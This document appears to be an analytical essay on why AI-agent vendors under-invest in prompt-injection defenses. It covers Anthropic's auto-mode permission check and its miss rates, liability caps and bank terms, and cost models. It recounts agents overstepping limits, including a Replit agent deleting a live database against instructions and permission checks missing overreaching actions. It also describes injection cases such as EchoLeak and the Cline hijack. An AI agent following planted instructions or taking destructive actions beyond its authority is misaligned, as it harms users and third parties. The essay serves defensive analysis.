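Writing rules in advance didn't solve the problem, since participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off most decisions. Yan added some people to the rule-writing group after the random assignment, and its difference from the second group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups reported feeling similarly in control. A vendor that judged its permission design by customer satisfaction would therefore have little reason to prefer the design that blocked the most.

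### How the automated check works

In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. Some actions, such as reading files and editing files within the project, skip the review because they are usually harmless or easy to undo. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go through two stages:

1. A fast filter gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
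2. If the filter flags the action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons before it decides.

If the check blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The design partly isolates the checking model, which sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the web pages and files the agent has read, so planted text can't reach it directly. The agent's explanations are also withheld, because a hijacked or overeager agent might persuade the checking model to approve a command it should block. A separate scanner looks for suspicious instructions in incoming content and warns the agent about them. The agent still reads that content, though, and if it is fooled, the checking model has to recognize the harm from the command alone.

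Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real actions) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17 percent is about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some proposed code hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

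The second stage makes the product much less annoying but also less secure. The filter alone would have missed far fewer dangerous actions, but it would have blocked about one harmless action in twelve. Users might well have turned it off, so the two-stage version may prevent more harm overall. A vendor that cared only about sales would also choose the two-stage version.

### What the check still misses

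Anthropic later gave the checking model more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the check with synthetic attacks before and after some of these changes. The miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the revised check caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught.

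Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have done different work in each. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the overall rate of harm in either mode.

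Independent tests on tasks chosen to be difficult have produced much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests that didn't make clear how far it could go. Auto mode missed 81 percent of the actions that went too far. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which the check never reviewed. Among the actions it did review, it still missed 70 percent of those that went too far, and it blocked 32 percent of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17 percent, because the workload was so different.

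*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a November comparison of newer versions of three products on the same 128 tasks. The automated checks approved 54 percent of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80 percent in Qwen Code and 93 percent in OpenAI's Codex. They were not reliably more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one.

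But 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old test files without mentioning that some belong to a colleague. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits, the checks' miss rates for those 132 actions fell from 67–92 percent to 8–26 percent. The checks also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

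The user is most useful for establishing whose files are involved, because the user knows and the model can only guess. The best time to provide that information seems to be in the original request, since the user may have stopped reading approval prompts by the fiftieth one.

Yang and colleagues' tasks mostly concern agents that overreach by accident. The evidence on prompt injection is more favorable to auto mode, since an outside test commissioned by Anthropic recorded no successful attacks on its newest models with the check on. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approvals don't work but wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious software package that poses as a normal part of the job, but a tired user would probably approve such a package too.

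### A defense that customers want

Anthropic first offered auto mode to people who had turned prompts off. In March, it described the check as a big improvement for them but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. Anthropic launched a preview on 24 March and, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), released the feature generally on 10 July. Hall's *PSA* (2026) reported that auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. Anthropic's product documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, now lists it as the starting setting for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, except for organizations using the configuration for US health-privacy rules. The documentation also warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

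Interrupting users less often has clear commercial value. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans ship about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed code changes), though more productive developers may have been quicker to adopt auto mode, so it may not have caused the whole difference. In *Running auto mode in production*, Anthropic's collection of customer stories, Vorwerck (2026) says that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. At the robotics company Nuro, an engineer started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests waiting in the morning, which would not have been possible if the agent had stopped for approval every few minutes.

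These gains matter more as agents produce more work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents write.

Auto mode costs money to run because each check uses extra tokens. In August, Anthropic stopped charging for those tokens on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. It planned to do the same for Enterprise and API customers, but according to the documentation, separate checking calls still count toward their usage. In many newer sessions, Anthropic's servers run the check as part of the agent's ordinary requests, so there are no separate calls to bill. Anthropic was evidently willing to pay for a defense that made its product more attractive.

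Some customers still confirm certain actions themselves. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, but its platform engineering manager configured it not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto still checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. Users can pay closer attention to prompts when they are asked about only a few important actions. Many products don't make this easy, though. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which reviewed five commercial agents, found that the only alternative to frequent prompts was often an automated reviewer that users had little or no control over.

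### Why users skip defenses too

Turning prompts off can be a sensible choice for the user. In Yan's study, people who decided on every action took about 8 seconds for each. For a developer whose time is worth $60 an hour, that is about 13 cents per prompt. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous and the developer catches 13.6 percent of those, reviewing prompts is worthwhile only if an average dangerous command would cost the developer more than about $9,800. If fatigue cuts the catch rate to 5 percent, the threshold rises to about $27,000. The wage and the rate of dangerous commands are my assumptions, but whatever their values, the less carefully people review prompts, the less reason they have to keep them on.

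The calculation also counts only losses that fall on the person clicking. If the accountant from the earlier example switches off confirmation and the assistant leaks a client's tax return, much of the harm falls on the client. The externality therefore arises between users and third parties as well as between vendors and customers. Even if a vendor ships a strict default, users could still save themselves time by putting other people's security at risk.

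Auto mode avoided this problem because it saved users the time they were spending on prompts. Customers would have wanted it even if they had cared nothing about security, and Anthropic could justify the cost by the extra work its agents got done. Isolation lacks this selling point, because a design like CaMeL leaves more tasks unfinished and saves no time for a customer who has already switched the prompts off.

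## Who bears the loss when an attack succeeds?

A vendor would have a reason to build even an unpopular defense like isolation if it had to pay for the attacks that the defense would prevent. Suppose someone hijacks the accounting firm's inbox assistant and obtains fifty clients' tax returns. The firm has to find out what happened, tell the clients and perhaps compensate them, and the clients risk identity theft. The vendor's systems still work, and it keeps collecting subscription fees. It shares in the loss only if the firm cancels or demands a refund, or if somebody sues.

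### Four incidents

In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's mail and documents, leak information to an attacker without the recipient clicking on anything. The flaw, which Aim named EchoLeak, could have exposed any data Copilot was able to access for that employee. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and reported that no customers had been affected. Microsoft's known losses were the repair work and some bad publicity.

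A software supply-chain attack reached users in February 2026. The makers of Cline, a popular coding agent, used an AI agent to sort public bug reports. The security researcher Adnan Khan showed that text in a report could hijack this agent and eventually let an attacker obtain the credentials for publishing Cline's software. About a week later, someone published an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. According to Khan, another person had found his test and used the same weakness. Users downloaded the altered version roughly 4,000 times in the eight or so hours it was available. It installed a second agent, OpenClaw, without users' permission.

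OpenClaw is not malware, so the damage was apparently small, but the attacker could have used the same access to distribute a program that steals passwords. Cline's makers had to replace their credentials and release a clean version, and each affected developer had to notice the extra program and remove it. Those developers had no say in how Cline sorted its bug reports, and because the tool is free, they had no subscription fee to reclaim.

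*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a 2026 demonstration in which the company Manifold Security got Anthropic's Claude for Chrome to read a user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Another extension in the same browser could fake the user's click and start one of the agent's built-in tasks. The flaw exposes the same people as prompt injection does, the user and everyone who has written to them, though it isn't prompt injection in the strict sense because the attacker doesn't plant any text. Manifold rated it high severity by default, and critical for users who had let the agent act without asking. If a real attack had hit one of those users, Anthropic could have pointed out that the user chose the riskier setting.

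The most visible vendor response followed a loss that involved no attacker. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, despite an instruction to leave the system unchanged. According to the newsletter secureagentics, Replit's chief executive apologized publicly, and the company added a planning-only mode and separated test and live systems more strictly. The chief executive also promised a refund to the customer, Jason Lemkin, a well-known software investor who had been describing the project online. The loss was obvious, its cause was clear, and Lemkin had an audience. A vendor has much less reason to respond when a hijacked agent quietly copies a database.

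There is no public record of the vendor compensating a third party in any of the four cases. Four cases are too few to establish how often vendors do this, and two of them came from researchers, who publish what they find, while criminals have no reason to announce a successful attack.

### How common are real attacks?

The best measurements of prompt injection count attempted attacks. Google's security researchers searched archived public web pages for planted instructions and reported in April 2026 that the number of malicious ones rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Most were crude. A planted instruction causes harm only if an agent reads and follows it, and the search couldn't measure how often that happened.

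In February 2026, Microsoft researchers reported on a milder and more commercial kind of manipulation. Over 60 days, they found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, often hidden behind buttons that offered an AI summary. The prompts instructed the user's assistant to remember the company as a trustworthy source. The victim later gets biased advice and would find it very hard to put a dollar value on the harm.

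More serious attacks are probably coming. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for indirect prompt injection. But counting crimes by agents that worked for criminals from the start would overstate the losses from hijacked products. Hong (2026), in *'You don't want rogue agents'*, cites a Cloud Security Alliance note on an apparent example, a campaign in which three AI agents allegedly breached at least 27 organizations and took more than 600,000 card records from two of them.

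There is no good estimate of the money lost to prompt injection. Many victims never find out. A company that discovers a leak may report the exposed data without identifying the injection that caused the leak. A bank that treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own may record a hijacked payment as authorized. The lack of recorded losses is therefore weak evidence that losses are small, though it doesn't support claims that they are large.

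### Liability caps

A widely repeated figure is that 88 percent of AI vendors cap their liability. Sneider, a consultant, attributes it in notes to TermScout and Stanford's CodeX center in March 2025 and rates its credibility as high. The figure appears in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, an article by Mack, a CodeX affiliate. The article uses data from TermScout, a company that rates the fairness of technology contracts. Mack compared "a sampling" of AI vendors' contracts with ordinary online software contracts but did not give the sample size.

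The 88 percent figure is less striking because 81 percent of the ordinary software contracts also had a cap. With an unknown sample, the difference of seven percentage points could be chance. The figure also covers AI vendors in general rather than sellers of agents, and it doesn't show how low the caps are. Mack writes that AI vendors often set them below industry norms but reports no amounts.

Mack also found that only 17 percent of the AI contracts included a warranty that the product would work as documented, compared with 42 percent of the software contracts. Without that warranty, a customer whose agent ignored an advertised safeguard would find it harder to argue that the vendor broke the contract.

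TermScout's *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist* reports that most online software contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees. OpenAI's consumer terms in force during 2025 capped its total liability at the greater of $100 and what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. For someone who had paid $20 a month for all 12 months, the cap was $240.

A business customer gets a higher cap, but it can still be far smaller than the loss. If the accounting firm pays $30 a month for each of 40 employees, a cap of 12 months' fees is $14,400. If the leaked tax returns cost the firm $500,000, the vendor would owe at most 2.9 percent of that, even if the firm won its case. Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher cap for data breaches, but small firms and consumers usually have to accept the standard terms.

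A cap also affects which defenses are worth building. Suppose isolation reduces the cost of a successful attack from $500,000 to $50,000 by keeping the agent away from most of the files. The firm would save $450,000 per attack, but the vendor would still owe $14,400. If better training halved the number of successful attacks instead, the vendor's expected payments would halve too. A vendor with a low cap therefore has some reason to make attacks rarer but almost no reason to limit the damage from each one, which is what isolation and tool restriction do best.

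### Who pays when a third party sues?

The firm's clients never signed the vendor's contract, so its liability cap doesn't bind them, and in principle they could sue the vendor for the full amount. Many vendors protect themselves with an indemnity, a promise by the customer to cover the vendor's losses if someone else makes a claim.

According to the newsletter secureagentics, Anthropic's commercial terms leave customers to judge whether the model's output suits their purpose, and customers must indemnify Anthropic against claims arising from their use of it. It describes OpenAI's terms as comparable. PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'* quotes broader language from Docker, which makes tools for software developers. Docker disclaims liability for "any action taken, Output generated, or omission by an AI Agent", whether or not anyone authorized or could have foreseen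 the action. Docker also requires customers to defend it against third-party claims over what agents do. PromptArmor sells a service that tracks such clauses, so it has a commercial interest in finding alarming ones.

If a client won $200,000 from a vendor with an indemnity like Docker's, the vendor could demand the money from the accounting firm. The loss would stay with the vendor only if the firm couldn't pay or a court refused to enforce the clause. The indemnity thus protects the vendor from much of the liability that the cap doesn't limit.

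Some AI companies promise to indemnify their customers, but mainly against intellectual property claims, such as when an agent produces text that infringes a copyright. These promises do little for a customer whose agent sends tax returns to a stranger. Mack found that only 33 percent of AI vendors offered even the intellectual property protection.

Splunk, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, takes on somewhat more responsibility. As PromptArmor reads its terms, Splunk remains liable for defects in its AI features and for its own gross negligence or misconduct. Customers must review and approve the agent's actions, and must indemnify Splunk for claims that result if they don't. Who bears the loss then depends largely on whether a successful prompt injection counts as a defect. A customer could argue that an agent is defective if it follows an attacker's instructions. Splunk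 could answer that every language model has this weakness, and that this is why the contract requires human review.

That duty of review shifts a great deal of risk to the customer and provides very little protection, since Anthropic's paid testers refused few dangerous commands. A customer who has promised to supervise every action will find it hard to blame the vendor for a harmful one they missed.

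The deployer usually handles the official response too. Under UK data protection law, the organization that decides why and how to use personal data must report a serious leak to the regulator. As secureagentics explains, if injected text makes a support agent email a patient's medical history to a stranger, the company that deployed the agent has to report it, even if the flaw was in the vendor's design. The UK regulator suggested in January 2026 that this division of responsibility won't always be workable and that suppliers may eventually have to build in stronger controls. Liability law determines whether victims can recover their losses from vendors despite these contracts, and deployers can insure against some of these losses.

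### Unauthorized payments

When an agent spends money, banks, card networks and merchants also have a stake in who takes the loss. Banks have recently tried to settle this in their terms and conditions.

JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* make customers responsible for errors their AI agents make in carrying out instructions, including "if it performs unintended actions or exceeds the authority you gave it". The clause doesn't mention attacks, but a hijacked agent does both of those things. The clause doesn't settle every dispute over an account, because the terms preserve the bank's legal obligations to its clients and any other agreement a customer has with the bank takes precedence.

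Wells Fargo updated its Online Access Agreement on 24 November 2026. In its summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, the bank says it "may" treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came from the customer. The agreement itself, as quoted in *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026), is stricter. Wells Fargo considers an agent's transactions to be "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification". The bank does not screen what agents do, even when they act on manipulated inputs, and customers have to keep proof that they withdrew an agent's access.

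Citi revised its terms the same month and now treats everything an outside agent does with a customer's permission as the customer's own action, even if someone hacks the agent, according to a Korean report (송, 2026, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*).

These terms may be weaker than they look, at least for consumers. Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers from personal accounts, usually limits a customer's loss to $50 if the customer promptly reports an unauthorized transfer. Banks can't remove that protection by contract. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warned banks in January that they might be bearing the risk of agents' mistakes without realizing it.

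The dispute is over what "unauthorized" means. If a customer lends a friend a bank card and the friend overspends, the rule generally treats the spending as authorized until the customer tells the bank to stop it. A bank can argue that an agent with the customer's login is like the friend. But transfers by a thief who obtained the card by fraud are unauthorized, and a customer can argue that the attacker who planted the instructions is like the thief. Neither comparison fits exactly, because the customer gave the agent access willingly but never dealt with the person who decided where the money went. The customer's argument seems stronger for a hijacking than for an ordinary mistake, such as an agent ordering the wrong size of shoe.

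Suppose an attacker makes an agent send $2,000 from a personal account, and the customer reports it the next day. If the transfer counts as unauthorized, the customer loses at most $50 and the bank must cover the rest. If it counts as authorized, the customer loses $2,000. In either case, the agent vendor pays nothing unless it volunteers a refund or someone wins a claim against it.

When an agent pays by credit card, the merchant can also bear the loss. US law limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorized use to $50, and the major card networks often waive that amount. If the cardholder's dispute succeeds, either the card issuer or the merchant absorbs the cost of the purchase, depending largely on how the merchant verified the buyer. A merchant could therefore lose both the goods and the payment because of a flaw in an agent it knew nothing about.

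Business accounts have much less protection than consumer accounts. Wells Fargo's agreement excludes them from its consumer liability limits, so if the accounting firm's assistant paid a false invoice, the firm would probably bear the whole loss. Small business owners may not realize that the protections on their personal accounts don't cover their business accounts.

The industry hasn't settled who bears the loss. A JPMorgan payments executive told Tearsheet that there "aren't clean answers quite yet" on who is responsible when an agent follows its instructions but buys the wrong thing. California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses from AI agents to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

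### Banks have a defense of their own

Banks have also stopped many agents from reaching accounts. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in October that the bank would not let just any outside agent in, because the risk to clients and the bank was too great. Hong reports that JPMorgan blocks agents that it detects logging in with a customer's credentials but lets customers share data through approved services. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi also bars agents from logging in or making transactions. Bank of America is limiting access until it works out who is liable for payments that an AI authorizes, and it wants a person to approve money leaving an account.

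This is tool restriction imposed by the bank rather than the agent vendor. It fits the idea that companies take precautions when they might have to pay, since banks can't be sure their terms will protect them. But banks have another motive. According to Albu, US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. Several large banks are also building their own assistants (Colliander 2026, *Bankerna*). A bank that worried only about losses could have chosen a narrower restriction. The German bank Scalable Capital, for example, lets customers trade through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, but the customer must approve each trade and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money.

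One clause in JPMorgan's terms could send losses back to agent vendors. Anyone who uses the bank's systems to access data on an account that isn't theirs must indemnify the bank for resulting losses, including those from a breach of their own systems. The bank can also claim the cost of investigating, notifying customers and monitoring their credit. A vendor whose servers log in to customers' accounts appears to be covered, though the clause doesn't single out AI companies. A vendor might not be covered if its agent runs on the customer's computer. JPMorgan would also have to persuade a court that a vendor accepted these terms merely because its software used the site. If the bank succeeded, the vendor would owe money to a large bank with good lawyers and detailed records, and its contract with the customer wouldn't protect it.

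### How losses return to the vendor

Refunds are the easiest way for a customer to recover money, but they rarely exceed the subscription price. Losing a customer can cost the vendor more. If the accounting firm cancels after its $500,000 loss, the vendor loses $14,400 in revenue over the next year. Even if the vendor also paid its full liability cap, its total cost would be less than 6 percent of the firm's loss. That share could be much higher if the firm would otherwise have stayed for many years, or if the news drove away other customers. It would be close to zero if the firm blamed an employee for the leak or never discovered it.

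Lawsuits could recover the largest sums, but the victim has to know about the attack, trace it to the agent and overcome any contract terms that limit the vendor's liability. A client who finds a fraudulent tax filing in their name will probably never learn that an accountant's AI assistant read an email containing malicious instructions. The table shows where each kind of loss first falls and how it might reach the vendor.

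| Loss | Who bears it first | How it can return to the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing the product | Vendor | The vendor pays directly |
| Investigating a leak and notifying people | Deployer | A contract claim, usually up to the cap; a canceled subscription |
| Misuse of clients' personal data | Third parties | A lawsuit, though an indemnity may pass the bill to the deployer |
| Deleted or altered files | User or deployer | A refund; lost customers, especially if the damage becomes public |
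| Altered software that reaches other users | The people who install it | Lost users; lawsuits |
| Payment from a personal account | Customer or bank, depending on whether it counts as authorized | A refund; possibly a claim by the bank |
| Credit card purchase | Cardholder, card issuer or merchant | A refund; possibly a claim by the issuer or merchant |
| Payment from a business account | Usually the deployer | A contract claim, usually up to the cap; a canceled subscription |
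| Biased advice from a manipulated assistant | User | Lost customers, if users ever notice |

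## When does it pay a vendor to skip a defense?

A vendor may profit from adding a cheap defense even if it bears few of the losses from attacks, and it may be right to leave out an expensive one even if it bears all of them.

Suppose a defense prevents *H* dollars of expected harm a month. The vendor loses *M* in profit margin, because the agent finishes fewer tasks or drives customers away, and pays *R* to run the defense. If the internalized share is *s*, the vendor gains from adopting the defense when

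*sH* > *M* + *R*.

Users also lose something when a task goes unfinished: the benefit they would have had beyond the price they pay. If that loss is *U*, everyone taken together gains from the defense when

*H* > *M* + *R* + *U*.

The vendor tends to skip worthwhile defenses because it counts only part of the harm. It also ignores *U*, so it can adopt a defense that frustrates users more than it protects anyone. This second mistake happens only if the vendor internalizes a large share of the harm, which few vendors seem to do.

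### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. An agent handles one million tasks a month and completes 80 percent of them. A completed task is worth $0.50 to the vendor and $0.50 to the user. One task in 100,000 ends in a successful attack, which does $10,000 of damage. The vendor is considering an automated check that costs $0.01 per task. It would cut successful attacks to one in a million tasks but lower task completion to 75 percent.

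| Monthly effect of the check | Amount |
|---|---|
| Harm avoided (nine fewer attacks) | $90,000 |
| Vendor's lost margin on 50,000 unfinished tasks | $25,000 |
| Users' lost benefit on the same tasks | $25,000 |
| Running cost, paid by the vendor | $10,000 |

The check prevents $90,000 of harm a month at a total cost of $60,000, so it is worth having. The vendor's part of the cost is $35,000, so it gains only if it would otherwise bear more than 39 percent of that harm. The vendor of the accounting firm's inbox assistant bore less than 6 percent of the loss from the leaked tax returns. At 6 percent, the vendor in this example would save $5,400 a month, which is less than the $10,000 running cost alone, so it would reject the check even if task completion didn't fall.

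Some users might also leave. If 5 percent of the tasks move to a rival without the check, the vendor's cost rises to about $53,000 a month and the threshold to about 59 percent. The rival earns the margin on those tasks, so the check's net benefit to everyone together falls only because they are no longer protected, from $30,000 to $28,500. Competition can therefore make a vendor drop a defense that is almost as valuable overall as before.

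If attacks were half as common, the check would prevent $45,000 of harm and still cost $60,000, so skipping it would be efficient. The check breaks even at one successful attack in 150,000 tasks. Since there is no good estimate of how often real attacks succeed, a vendor could honestly believe that attacks on its product succeed less often than that. But even at the halved attack rate, a vendor that paid for more than 78 percent of the harm would adopt the check, because it ignores the $25,000 of the cost that falls on users. Making vendors pay for all the harm could therefore produce agents that are too cautious, unless frustrated users cancel or insist on a lower price, which would pass their loss on to the vendor.

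The result is just as sensitive to task completion. At the original attack rate, the check is worth adding if it lowers completion by less than 8 points. When Peters-Gill and colleagues added CaMeL to GPT-5.5, completion fell by about 5 points on equipment tasks and 13 points on their version of AgentDojo. If everything else in the example stayed the same, CaMeL would be worth adding for the equipment tasks but not for the AgentDojo tasks.

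A vendor can also apply the check selectively. Suppose a tenth of the tasks, those that can move money or private data, account for nine-tenths of the successful attacks. Checking only those tasks would prevent $81,000 of harm and cost the vendor $3,500, so the threshold would fall to about 4 percent, and even a vendor with a 6 percent internalized share would adopt the check. This assumes the vendor can identify the dangerous tasks beforehand, which is easier when the danger comes from a particular tool than when it depends on the user's intent. Still, a low internalized share discourages a narrow defense much less than it discourages one that slows down the whole product.

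### Older security markets

Security researchers studied the same problem long before AI agents. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard*, which he presented in December 2001, argues that bad incentives cause insecurity at least as much as bad technology does. People often trace the field of security economics to that paper, as Anderson later recalled in *Security Economics*.

His main example is fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. On this account, liability changes what a company buys as well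 as how much it spends. The bank terms that treat an agent's payments as the customer's own shift the burden of proof toward the customer, as in Britain.

Anderson also relays the economist Hal Varian's observation that computer users might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own machines, but would hardly spend $1 to stop those machines from being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft. The owner of a hijacked agent that sends malicious email to strangers has a similarly weak incentive to pay for preventing it.

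Two other points in the paper help explain why a vendor might postpone security it expects to need. In markets where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, the company that gets ahead early can win most of the customers, so "We'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" is a rational policy. A company that wants to become the standard platform also has to attract outside developers, and strict security makes their work harder. With CaMeL, for example, developers must document the exact format of every tool's output. A vendor that wants thousands of outside tools for its agent has a reason to ask less of the people who build them.

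The analogy with early software has limits. Agents don't obviously become more useful as more people use them, the way telephones do, and customers can often switch the underlying model easily. The pressure to be first probably matters most for agents that are deeply connected to a company's other systems, and those agents can also do the most damage.

### How much protection is worth buying?

Anderson explains why the wrong party may be in charge of security. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, ask how much a company should spend when the losses are its own. In their model, *v* is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds without extra security, and *L* is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that somebody attempts one. If the company spends *z*, the probability of success falls to *S*(*z*, *v*). The company chooses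 *z* to maximize

[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*.

It should keep spending until one more dollar of security prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. The first dollars do the most good, so it should usually stop well before it is fully protected. For two broad families of the function *S*, Gordon and Loeb prove that the best amount never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss without extra security. (The similarity to the 39 percent threshold above is a coincidence. Their figure limits how much to spend, while the threshold is a share of the harm.)

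The loss in this model is the company's own, including lost profits from future sales. A company that pays for only part of the damage therefore spends less on defense, sometimes much less. In one numerical case, *L* = $400,000 and every attempted attack succeeds if the company spends nothing. The table applies the model's formula to companies that bear different shares of that loss.

| Share of the loss the company bears | Spending | Attempts that succeed | Spending plus everyone's expected loss |
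|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100,000 | 50% | $300,000 |
| 50% | about $41,000 | 71% | about $324,000 |
| 25% or less | $0 | 100% | $400,000 |

If the company bears only a quarter of the loss, even the first dollar of security doesn't pay for itself, so the company spends nothing. The cutoff depends on the numbers, but an agent vendor that bears a small share of the loss can likewise have reason to skip a defense altogether rather than just weaken it.

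The model also assumes that even a small amount spent on security buys some protection. This suits extra training or testing, but isolation requires a redesign before it protects anyone. Gordon and Loeb note that a large enough fixed cost rules out any investment. Suppose the check in the worked example also needed a redesign that cost $50,000 a month, spread over the product's life. The total monthly cost would be $110,000, and the check would no longer be worth having. A vendor with ten times as many tasks would prevent $900,000 of harm for $650,000. A small vendor can therefore be right to skip a design that a large one should adopt, though it might do better to buy the protected version from another company.

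### Attackers respond to defenses

The worked example treats the number of attacks as fixed, but attackers look for easy targets. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models an attacker who reacts to the defense. The defender first decides how much to invest in finding holes in an AI system and in repairing the damage after a break-in. The attacker sees this investment and chooses how hard to search for holes. If the defender finds holes and makes repairs fast enough, searching is no longer worth the attacker's money.

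Deterring attackers can still cost more than the losses it prevents. The price of finding holes determines whether the defender does best to add nothing, buy some protection and accept continued attacks, or deter attackers completely. Full deterrence is worth buying only below a certain price, which is proportional to the defender's loss, so the threshold is ten times lower for a vendor that bears only a tenth of the loss. Where partial protection is best and repair speed is held fixed, the best rate of finding holes rises with the square of the loss. A vendor that bears half the loss would therefore look for holes at only a quarter of the rate that would be best if it bore the whole loss, unless its existing efforts already exceed that.

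Attackers may also move to another product. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* extends Gordon and Loeb's model and allows for this. If half of the attacks that one vendor prevents hit a rival's customers instead, the overall benefit is half of what the vendor would calculate from its own figures. But if defenses became common enough to make prompt injection unprofitable, even users of undefended agents would benefit. The worked example leaves out both effects.

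### When checking costs more than the work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as cheaper and more capable agents produce more work, checking it will become the main limit on the value of AI. The cost of automating a task falls with the price of computing, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and falls much more slowly. As a result, agents can cheaply do a growing range of work that nobody can afford to check. Companies will still deploy agents for this work because they gain from the output while others bear part of the risk. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Trojan Horse" externality, and want liability rules that make companies pay for rare but severe losses.

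In the worked example, one approval prompt per task would cost users $130,000 a month at the earlier estimate of 13 cents per prompt. That is more than the $100,000 of harm from all the attacks, so leaving those tasks unchecked would be efficient as well as profitable. Prompting users only about the riskiest tenth of tasks would cost $13,000 and guard against $90,000 of harm. This would be worthwhile only if users caught more than 14 percent of those attacks, which is slightly more than the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused. The vendor has little reason to do this calculation, because the prompts take up users' time rather than its own.

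Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the two may have the same blind spots. The worry is reasonable when a vendor uses one model for both jobs, but Anthropic's automated check still did far better than its testers. Isolation also weakens their argument. Human attention is scarce, as they say, but defenses like isolation need very little of it because they don't depend on anyone judging each action.

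### Competing vendors and their model provider

The rule so far treats the vendor as a single company making one decision. In practice, many vendors build on the same model and compete for the same customers. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models such a supply chain, with one model provider and several competing firms that use its model. Only the firms pay for accidents, through fines or damage to their reputations. The game has four stages:

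1. The provider decides how much to invest in making its model safer, which helps every firm.
2. Each firm negotiates separately with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much more to invest in safety for its own product.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and the market sets their prices.

Investment here mostly means collecting data and doing more safety training. A firm's cost per unit of output is

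*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>*β*</sup>.

The provider collects *n* pieces of safety data and the firm collects *k*. The exponent *ρ*, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the provider's general data carries over to the firm's particular job. The parameter *b* measures how much the firm suffers from accidents that more data could prevent, and *β* measures how quickly the data reduces them. The cost *a* remains even with a perfectly trained model.

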